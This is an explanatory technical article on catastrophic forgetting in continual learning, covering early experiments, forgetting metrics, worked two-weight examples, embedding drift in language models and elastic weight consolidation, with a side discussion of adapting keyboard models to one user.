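# Catastrophic forgetting in incremental learning, and how adapting a shared model to one user differs

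## Learning in sequence, and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks or data caused by training on new ones. It affects artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind modern image recognition and language models. A network that learns to recognise one group of objects and then trains only on a second group often fails on the first after only a little new training. It is a main obstacle to incremental learning (also called continual learning), which means training one model on tasks or data that arrive in sequence so that it does well on all of them. Forgetting also occurs when someone further trains a copy of a finished model for a single user, though the loss may matter much less there.

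### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network computes numbers from other numbers. If the input is a picture of a handwritten digit, the first numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The weights contain everything the network has learned, and even a small network for reading digits can have nearly half a million of them.

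Training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. For classification the usual loss on one picture is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer: about 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 2.3 if p is only 0.1. Gradient descent is the usual way of lowering it. For every weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly; the list of these slopes is the gradient. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

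θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. Training repeats the step thousands of times, each time on a small batch of examples.

L is computed only from the examples in the current batch. A step that helps the network read the 2s in a batch may well harm its reading of 0s, and if the batch contains no 0s, L doesn't measure that harm. Ordinary training can tolerate this because it shuffles all the data together first. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) formally states the assumption behind most supervised methods, that every example is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. Under that assumption, each batch is a small random sample of all the data, so 0s soon appear again and their gradient pushes the weights back.

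In incremental learning, examples from different tasks are not shuffled together. The network trains on many examples from one task, then many from the next, and while it trains on the second task, no gradient acts to preserve its performance on the first. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured the difference this makes using twenty tasks, each consisting of pictures of digits rotated by a different fixed angle. A small network classified 83% of test pictures correctly after one pass through the shuffled data, but 53% when it was trained on the tasks one after another.

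An obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep all the old data and shuffle the new data in, but Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, call this impractical in many cases because storage is costly and privacy rules may forbid keeping the data. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, companies often do retrain from scratch on everything, despite the great cost of computation, because updating a large network on new data alone does not work. They also point out that a network that forgets the first of two tasks can learn both if the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting comes from the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity in the network.

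### The first experiments

In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that learning a new task would interfere only mildly with earlier ones, since it makes many small changes to the weights and their effects on the earlier tasks might mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 with school arithmetic, in an experiment described in French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* ("connectionist" was the usual word for neural-network models of the mind). McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the 17 "ones" facts, 1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, 2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2, and kept testing it on the ones.

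Within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, the network's accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the ones right. At first, the new training disrupted even 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

People also forget when new material competes with old, so McCloskey and Cohen compared a neural network's forgetting with that of people. In a classic study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. A network put through a similar procedure lost the first list almost entirely, at a stage of practice where people still got about half of it right. The network could learn both lists when it was trained on them together.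 McCloskey and Cohen tried adding units, changing the step size, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes solved the problem. They called the network's forgetting "catastrophic" because they saw it as different in kind from ordinary human forgetting.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result by modeling recognition tests. In these tests, people study a list of items and later judge whether they have seen a given item before. Ratcliff trained networks on items one after another. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items, and further learning could make them worse at telling studied items from new ones, although one would expect practice to help. Several modified networks, including one with knowledge learned in advance, solved neither problem.

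By the time of French's review, the cause was fairly clear in outline. A network of this kind stores everything in one set of shared weights. This sharing lets it generalise to new inputs and cope with damaged ones, but it also means that each new change to the weights can affect every old item. French treats forgetting as part of an older and wider problem, the trade-off between stability (the ability to keep old knowledge) and plasticity (the ability to take in new knowledge). Freezing the weights gives perfect stability but prevents learning, while letting them change freely with each new batch gives maximum plasticity but leaves old knowledge unprotected.

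French also draws a parallel with animals. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They readjusted to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8, as if they had forgotten the first delay. Rats that had practised both delays during the same period could later switch between them quickly. This evidence is only suggestive, but networks can likewise be trained on tasks in sequence or on a mixture of them.

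### Three settings

By the late 2010s, many methods had been proposed to reduce forgetting, but a method that did well in one paper could fail badly in another. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) traced much of this inconsistency to how much information the network is given at test time about which task an image comes from, a detail that papers often overlooked. Depending on that information, the same sequence of training data can pose three problems of quite different difficulty.

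A network can train on the ten handwritten digits as five tasks in sequence, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. After the last task, it is shown a 2.

In task-incremental learning, the network is also given the pair the picture belongs to, here the second, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, it is not given the pair, but it only has to classify the digit as even or odd, whichever pair the digit comes from. Learning to drive in sunshine and then in snow has this structure, since the job stays the same while the conditions change. In class-incremental learning, the network is not given the pair and must choose among all ten digits.

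van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran this test under all three settings, with the pairs drawn at random for each of twenty runs. They compared a network trained on the pairs in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, with one trained on all the digits at once. The percentages are average test accuracy over the five pairs at the end of training.

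| Setting | Question about a picture of a 2 | Trained in sequence | Trained on everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | From the pair 2 and 3, which is it? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it the even or the odd member of its pair? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The two lower figures in the middle column are very near the scores of a network that remembers only the last task. A network that identifies the last two digits perfectly and gets every other digit wrong scores 20%. One that is perfect on the last pair and guesses between two options on the other four pairs scores 60%. After sequential training, then, the network kept almost nothing from the first four tasks in these two settings. The task-incremental figure is higher mainly because that setting is easier. Each pair has its own output units,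 and knowing the pair rules out the other eight answers.

If the task is known, forgetting can be avoided entirely by keeping a separate small network for each task. It is harder to outperform those separate networks by using what is learned on one task to improve performance on others, and most of the methods that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias tried did not outperform them.

The class-incremental setting is hardest because the network must distinguish digits that never appeared in the same batch, such as 1 and 2, which is a problem beyond forgetting. Even if it learned to tell 2 from 3 while perfectly keeping its ability to tell 0 from 1, neither skill would let it tell 1 from 2. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method, adds a retention term to the loss, a penalty that holds the model near its earlier weights. It scored 99.1% in the task-incremental setting but 20.6% in the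 class-incremental one, hardly better than no protection. Storing 100 old pictures of each digit and mixing them into later training, which puts 1s and 2s together, raised the class-incremental score to 88.8%.

### The accuracy matrix

To say how much a model has forgotten, one has to test it more than once. The standard procedure is to keep a separate test set for every task and, each time training on a task ends, to test the model on all the tasks so far. Write a(t,i) for the accuracy on task i after training on task t. The results form a matrix with a row for each stage of training and a column for each task. Here is an invented one for three tasks:

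| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

With T tasks in all, the final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

A = (1/T) × the sum, over i from 1 to T, of a(T,i)

In the example A = (0.60 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.75.

Average forgetting compares the last row with the best the model ever did on each earlier task:

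F = (1/(T−1)) × the sum, over i from 1 to T−1, of (the largest earlier a(t,i), minus a(T,i))

"Earlier" here means t from i to T−1. Task 1 fell from a peak of 0.86 to 0.60, a drop of 0.26, and Task 2 fell from a peak of 0.90 to 0.70, a drop of 0.20. So F = (0.26 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.23. The average excludes the last task because no other task comes after it.

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, starts from the accuracy just after the model learned each task:

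B = (1/(T−1)) × the sum, over i from 1 to T−1, of (a(T,i) − a(i,i))

That gives ((0.60 − 0.80) + (0.70 − 0.90)) / 2 = −0.20. A negative value means later training hurt performance on earlier tasks on average, and a positive value means it helped.

F and B differ here because training on task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 0.80 to 0.86, before training on task 3 lowered it. Backward transfer ignores the improvement. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) proposed the forgetting measure in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* to count everything the model had once learned, including improvements on old tasks during later training. If accuracy on each old task only falls, F is B with the sign reversed.

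Final average accuracy alone can hide whether a model forgot old tasks or failed to learn new ones. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note, a model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same 50% average as a model with the reverse scores, though the first model forgot the old task and the second never learned the new one. Forgetting and backward transfer detect only the first failure. To measure the second, Chaudhry and colleagues define intransigence, a model's inability to learn a new task, as the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus a(k,k). If a reference model scored 0.97 on task 3 in the example, intransigence there would be 0.97 − 0.95 = 0.02.

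Forgetting and intransigence together measure the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Strengthening the retention term lowers forgetting but raises intransigence. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) compared many methods on both measures and found that plain fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on the new data, was best at learning new tasks, and that retention terms made models worse at learning them.

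Longer training also improves learning of each task while increasing forgetting. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave their unprotected network five passes through each of the twenty rotated-digit tasks instead of one, backward transfer went from −0.08 to −0.40 and final average accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Those figures imply that average accuracy just after each task rose from about 0.61 to 0.81.

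Published figures depend on the setting and on how the average is defined. In the matrix, the meaning of a(t,i) for a picture of a 2 depends on whether the model chooses between 2 and 3 or among ten digits. "Average accuracy" can also mean the mean of the averages after every stage of training. In the invented example, the averages after each stage are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.75, so a paper could report 0.81 for a model that finishes at 0.75.

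Low accuracy does not prove that the knowledge is gone. French recounts that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and often found that a network which seemed to have lost everything recovered it very quickly. Later work found cases where the loss was deeper. Whether a model can relearn quickly makes no difference to a user who gets a wrong answer, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding how to repair the model.

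Researchers now use the same measures for language models and image generators, with Guo and colleagues replacing accuracy with a suitable quality score. Their standard concern is that fine-tuning a general chat model to improve its mathematics may make it worse at other things it used to do.

### Adapting a copy for one user

All of this assumes that one model must keep serving every task. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is a different case. Its maker trains a shared model on many users' data and gives it to all of them as a starting point. In the usual arrangement, federated averaging, the phones compute changes to the weights and the maker averages them. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (2020) gives the example of a user who types "I live in the state of". A single model would suggest the same state to everybody and so be wrong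 for most people. Local adaptation, or personalisation, continues training one phone's copy on what its owner types. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, tried this at Google on a keyboard with tens of millions of users. A significant fraction benefited, and because some might not, the researchers worked out conditions under which a phone switches to the adapted copy only if it serves that user better.

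If the copy on a phone in Ohio becomes worse at guessing what people in Texas type, the phone's owner loses little, and everyone else still has the shared model. Measured on all users' data, the copy has forgotten something, which counts against it by the standards of incremental learning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, object to treating all forgetting as harmful, and list cases where it is useful, such as erasing private data or removing knowledge that interferes with new learning. The keyboard is a harder case because its owner still wants most of what the shared model knew, including ordinary grammar, common words and the names of places they have never typed. How much of that can an adapted copy lose before its own user is worse off, and should its training try to prevent the loss as incremental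 learning does?

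## How learning a new task overwrites an old one

Forgetting happens even in a model with two weights, which is small enough that a reader can follow every step of training by hand.

### Two weights

The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its loss on an example is ½(output − target)². The gradient for each weight is the error (output minus target) multiplied by that weight's input, so a weight doesn't move if its input is 0, and both weights move by the same amount if the two inputs are equal.

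Task A is a single example with input (1, 0) and target 1. Both weights start at 0, so the output is 0, which is too low. Gradient descent raises w₁ until the weights are (1, 0) and the loss is zero.

Task B is also a single example, with input (1, 1) and target 0. The weights (1, 0) give an output of 1, so the error is 1 and training lowers both weights by equal amounts. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.9, −0.1) after one step and (0.82, −0.18) after two. They converge to (0.5, −0.5), where the output for B is 0. For A, the model now outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

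The model could have fit both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) give exactly 1 on A and 0 on B. But B's loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 0, and gradient descent stops at the point on that line nearest to where it started. Starting from (1, 0), it stops at (0.5, −0.5), about 0.71 away, whereas (1, −1) is 1 away. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) explain in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* that gradient descent converges to the nearest solution in any linear model with more weights than the task can determine.

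Repeating the tasks reduces forgetting. A second round on A moves the weights to (1, −0.5), and a second round on B moves them to (0.75, −0.75), so the error on A after B is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Every further round halves it again. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting fades when a fixed set of tasks keeps repeating, in a cycle or in random order, provided one set of weights solves them all. This is not guaranteed if each task appears only once. They construct long sequences after which the model has forgotten almost everything, even though one set of weights would have solved every task.

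### The curvature of the old loss

Nobody can solve a real network by hand, but a standard approximation describes what a small change in its weights does to the old task. Let θ be the weights after training on the old task and Δ the total change that the new training makes to them. Then

L_old(θ + Δ) − L_old(θ) ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the old loss at θ, and g·Δ is the sum of each weight's change times the slope for that weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures, or how fast each slope changes as the weights move. The second term is large when the new training moves the weights in directions where the old loss curves steeply upwards, and zero when it moves them only in directions where the old loss is flat.

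The first term matters if the old task is only half learned. A new step then raises the old loss if it goes along the old gradient, which points uphill, and lowers it if it goes against the gradient. Once training on the old task has finished, this term nearly vanishes, because gradient descent continues until almost no slope is left. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, concluded that forgetting then depends on the curvature of the old loss and on how far the weights move. Recent work such as *PLATE* (2026) starts from the same approximation to choose which directions of change to allow.

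In the two-weight model, the approximation is exact. At (1, 0), the slope of A's loss is zero, and its curvature is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. Training on B changed each weight by −0.5. The change in w₁ raises A's loss by ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125, which is the loss for an answer off by a half. The change in w₂ does not affect A's loss, so changing w₂ alone by −1 would have solved B without forgetting.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. For each of two tasks, they chose training settings that lead to either a flat or a sharply curved region of the loss. Their forgetting score was 1.6 when both regions were flat and 19.4 when both were sharp. It was 4.8 when only the first task's region was flat and 12.5 when only the second's was, so flatness around the old solution mattered more, as the formula implies. The settings also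 affected how far the weights moved, so the test does not fully isolate curvature. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting across networks of different scales, but also reports that the approximation gives no useful limit once the weights have moved far. Elastic weight consolidation and similar penalties use estimates of this curvature to select which weights to hold in place.

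### How alike the two tasks are

In the two-weight model, a moderately different new task does more damage than a very different one. Suppose task A stays the same and B's input is an arrow of length 1 at an angle φ to A's input, with a target chosen so that the weights (1, −1) still solve both tasks. After training on A, the model's error on B is sin φ. Correcting that error changes the answer on A by sin φ × cos φ, because cos φ measures how much the two inputs overlap.

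| Angle between the inputs | Error on B before training on it | Overlap with A | Resulting error on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If tasks A and B are nearly the same, learning A almost solves B, so there is little left to correct. If they have almost nothing in common, the correction is large but barely affects A. Evron and colleagues prove that in linear models, one pass through two tasks causes no forgetting, whatever the targets, only if every angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°. When training alternates repeatedly between the tasks, the angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks, because nearly identical tasks correct each other very slowly. By the formula in that paper, it falls from 45° after one round to about 13° after ten.

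In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained a network on one pair of classes, then on a second task with pictures made by blending the first task's pictures with unrelated ones. The network forgot the first task most at intermediate blends.

Forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's representations. When the first task contained only animals or only objects, a second task of the same kind caused less forgetting. But when the first task contained two animals and two objects, a second task made up of objects caused more forgetting of the old object classes than of the animals. Ramasesh and colleagues explain that a network trained to tell animals from objects represents them differently, so training on new objects causes little forgetting of the animals. Adding an "other" category of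 assorted pictures to the first task also reduced later forgetting.

One person's typing is similar to everyone else's in some ways and different in others, so someone adapting a model to a single user can't count on the new training being harmless, as it would be if the two were identical or unrelated.

### The collapse at the switch

The accuracy matrix has one row for each finished task, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes during training. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step. They trained the networks with replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. At each switch to a new task, accuracy on the old ones fell sharply and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

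Accuracy on old tasks can drop very far while a model learns a new one. On a sequence of twenty image tasks, final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracies that the old tasks reached during training averaged only 0.5%. In another test, De Lange and colleagues used three tasks made of rotated digits and increased the rotation between tasks from 10° to 80°. Final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average of the lowest accuracies fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

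They explain the gap by the gradients at the moment of the switch. The network already classifies the stored old examples correctly, so these examples produce almost no gradient and the new ones alone determine the first steps. The old examples counteract this only after the network's answers on them have gotten worse. A penalty for moving away from the old weights has the same weakness, since it is zero until the weights have moved, and De Lange and colleagues found the gap with such penalties too. These methods therefore preserve old knowledge partly by relearning it after it is lost.

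Experiments in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) showed that the drop in performance on old data appears even when training continues on all of that data. *Chunking* (2023) showed that it also appears when the new data comes from the same distribution as the old and differs only in arriving separately.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) extended the finding to programs that learn by trial and reward, in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Their programs balanced a pole in three tasks that had identical physics but mixed the sensor readings differently. With all four learning algorithms, performance on old tasks dropped sharply after at least one switch, although every update drew equally on all the tasks so far. Pusch and colleagues then tested weights along the straight line between the checkpoints saved before and after each switch.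 For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed close to its checkpoint level all along that line, so the weights could have moved between the checkpoints without the sharp drop, but training took a different path.

A model that serves people while it trains will therefore fail some of them for a while, even if its final score is good. A phone can avoid this by training a separate copy and switching to it only after testing it.

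### Where in the network the damage sits

Ramasesh and colleagues split ten classes of small photographs into two tasks of five and trained three kinds of network on one task and then the other. They then reset some layers to their values from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting those nearest the input restored far less. When they froze the layers nearest the input throughout the second task, the networks still learned it almost as well.

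Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a language model in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained the model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Freezing the bottom layers during that last stage raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%.

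The two experiments differ in data, architecture and task, so both results may hold. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, suspect that much of the wider disagreement comes from studies that measure how far weights moved, which does not prove that the movement caused the forgetting. They froze one group of weights at a time during training and measured how much this reduced forgetting.

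### Words that the new data never use

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its last layer has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and this row is called the token's output embedding. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and takes the dot product of h with each row to score that token. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient on its row is (p − 1)h when the token comes next and p·h when it does not, so training pulls the correct token's row towards h and pushes all the other rows away.

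Suppose a model that knows English now trains on Korean text. The row for an English word almost never gets a pull, but it gets a tiny push at every position, nearly always in the same direction. Under plain gradient descent these pushes would hardly matter. Most language models, however, train with an optimiser called Adam, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ then produces 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸), or 91% of a full-sized step. A gradient ten thousand times larger produces little more, so the unused rows drift almost as fast as they would with large gradients.

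Han and colleagues ran the freezing test on six models of 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, training each on Korean without any old data. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and computer code. In five of the models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean no worse. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed only 0.4% to 12.3%. Four of these five models have a separate table of input embeddings, and freezing the same number of weights in that table removed at most 2.6%. The smallest model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its chosen learning rate. At a lower rate, freezing its output embeddings in the same way removed 68.8% of the forgetting.

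After using freezing to diagnose the problem, Han and colleagues tried to fix it by raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, which cuts the 91% step in the example to about 0.1%. They tried this on eight models from four families, with up to 12 billion weights.

| Model | Rise in old-domain loss, ordinary training | Rise with larger ε on the output embeddings | Forgetting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
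| Pythia-160M (lower learning rate) | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

The change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of the eight models, and in these runs all seven learned Korean at least as well as they had without it. The range excludes Pythia-160M, whose training was unstable. The Pythia-410M result is less certain, because when Han and colleagues repeated that experiment with six random seeds instead of three, the average reduction fell to 32.7%. In two of the six runs, the change prevented little forgetting and the model also learned less Korean.

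How much this mechanism matters depends on the new data. For each new corpus, Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in the old text whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For Pythia-410M, that share was 33.9% with mathematics, 55.9% with code and 63.2% with Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order: 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657. In each of the three models tested, a higher share went with more forgetting, but the share did not predict how much different models would forget.

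When the new data was English instructions, vocabulary was hardly an issue, and the forgetting came mainly from changes in the body of the network. Freezing the output embeddings removed under 3% of the forgetting in each of the two Pythia models tested. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 27.9% of it in one and 39.7% in the other, but the models learned less of the new material. One person's messages also leave most of a vocabulary unused, but Han and colleagues tested whole domains rather than individuals, so it is an open question whether freezing parts of the model helps when adapting it to one user.

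Repairing the model after training mostly failed. Removing the drift that the unused rows shared reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, and removing all of their drift damaged the model's Korean. Han and colleagues conclude that as the rows drift, training also changes them in other ways that partly compensate for the drift, and that a later edit disturbs both.

### Erased or out of reach

When a model gets an old question wrong, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may still hold it but no longer produce it. Zheng and colleagues have the clearest evidence that the knowledge can remain. In their biography experiment, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on new people. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of these correctly when the retraining came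 early in training on the new people, and 96% when it came at the end. Retraining on some people's birthdays can't teach a model other people's birthdays, so the model must have kept the facts.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can lose facts in this way. They trained a model on two groups of invented people. Group A's details, such as hometowns and employers, came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. They then trained the model only on new people whose details came from B's half. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered although group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

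The collapse comes from overlap, as in the two-weight model. Questions about hometowns are all similar, so learning the new ones shifts the model's representation of every old one in roughly the same direction, towards the new answers. The differences between the old facts survive, but the shift hides them. Later the shift makes the new facts harder to tell apart too, because normalisation layers keep each representation at a fixed overall size, and a large common part leaves little room for what distinguishes one person from another. Training then reduces the shift. Meanwhile small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

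Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. Old facts came back during training when the new facts concerned invented people with random attributes, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it. They then removed the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, whereas removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

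A third kind of evidence is the speed of relearning, which Hetherington and Seidenberg measured in the 1980s. A model might relearn a fact quickly just because the names and format are familiar, so Zhou (2026) controlled for this in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. The study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on three sets of invented facts: one with correct answers, one with the names and answers shown but not linked, and one with wrong answers. After further training on about 3,000 unrelated facts, the model relearned the correctly taught facts faster than the others, and having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage. By a rougher estimate, earlier learning saved about 18% of the updates needed to teach a fact from scratch. The saving is modest, and the model had only partly forgotten the facts when relearning began.

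In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied image classifiers and separated shallow forgetting, where the network's own answers get worse, from deep forgetting, where even a new output layer trained on the old classes can no longer tell them apart. Pre-trained networks showed almost no deep forgetting. Networks trained from scratch did, but a small store of old examples prevented it. Preventing shallow forgetting took a far larger store. Without any old examples, weight decay, which routinely pulls all weights towards zero during training, gradually erodes what is left of the old classes. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a new output layer on a frozen network recovered 75.7% of the original ability. Such tests may overstate what survived, because they train the new layer on old examples and because features learned for the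 new task may also separate the old classes.

Surviving knowledge is sometimes hard to restore. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, moving the weights back toward the old task's checkpoint left accuracy near chance. Han and colleagues recovered under 5% by editing output embeddings, while Palit and colleagues restored most old facts with one edit to each matrix. These last two results are compatible because Palit and colleagues edited the whole body of a model that had learned a limited set of new facts, whereas Han and colleagues edited only the output rows of models that had trained on 40 million tokens of another language.

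## Penalising changes to weights that old tasks need

In the two-weight model, moving w₂ alone would have solved task B without harming task A. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applies this idea to a whole network. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared it to springs that pull each weight back towards its value after the old task, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to that task. They expected the network to still be able to learn the new task because many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so a solution to the new task probably lies near the old task's solution.

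### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. For two tasks with data D_A and D_B, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

Here log p(D_B | θ) is the negative of the loss on task B. The other term, log p(θ | D_A), is the log of the posterior after task A, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights given A's data. This posterior serves as the prior for task B. It contains all the information task A contributes, so anyone who knew it could discard A's data.

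Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a real network, but near the weights θ_A that training on A produced, it has a simple approximate form. The slope there is zero, so the approximation from the previous section keeps only its curvature term:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant

This is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on θ_A, and H is its precision, the inverse of its variance. High precision means that A's data pin a weight down tightly. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the remaining steps. If the network predicts A almost perfectly, H is roughly the number of examples in A times a table called the Fisher information. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that table, one number F_i per weight, and replaces the number of examples with an adjustable strength λ. The loss for task B becomes

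L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × the sum, over all weights i, of F_i (w_i − w_A,i)²

where w_A,i is the value of weight i after task A.

F_i measures how strongly small changes to weight i alter the model's predictions on old inputs. It is computed by sampling answers to those inputs from the model's own predicted probabilities, then averaging the squared derivative of each answer's log-probability with respect to weight i over answers and inputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this quantity because it equals the curvature of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and is never negative.

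### One weight, worked through

Suppose task A has loss L_A = 2w² and task B has loss L_B = 0.5(w − 1)². Training on A gives w = 0, where the curvature of L_A is 4, so F = 4. The EWC loss for task B is 0.5(w − 1)² + 2λw², which is smallest at w = 1/(1 + 4λ).

| λ | Final w | L_A | L_B | L_A + L_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
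| 10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

At λ = 1 the penalty is exactly L_A, so the result is the same as training on both tasks together. This is only true because L_A is a perfect parabola. In a real network, the penalty is close to the old loss near the old weights but may be badly wrong further away.

For a third task, C, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested adding a separate penalty for each old task, centred on the weights after that task. With λ = 1 in the example, the weight after B is 0.2, and F for task B is 1. The two penalties are then 2w² and 0.5(w − 0.2)², and their sum is lowest at w = 0.04. Even if C's loss did not depend on w, training on C would move w from 0.2 to 0.04, back towards the value that is best for A. Huszár explains that the weights after B already reflect the penalty for A, so the two penalties count A's data twice. A single penalty centred on the latest weights,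 with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added up, avoids this. Here it is 2.5(w − 0.2)², which matches L_A + L_B apart from a constant.

Online EWC works this way, so its storage does not grow as tasks accumulate. Its usual form, as van de Ven and Tolias describe it, also multiplies the running sum by a decay factor γ of at most 1 at every new task, so older tasks gradually count for less.

### Other ways to score a weight

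The simplest retention term penalises changes to all weights equally, as if every F_i were 1. In the two-weight model with λ = 1, training with this plain distance penalty ends at (0.67, −0.33), where the output is 0.67 on A (target 1) and 0.33 on B (target 0). EWC has F = (1, 0) in this model, so it does not penalise changes to w₂, and training reaches (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

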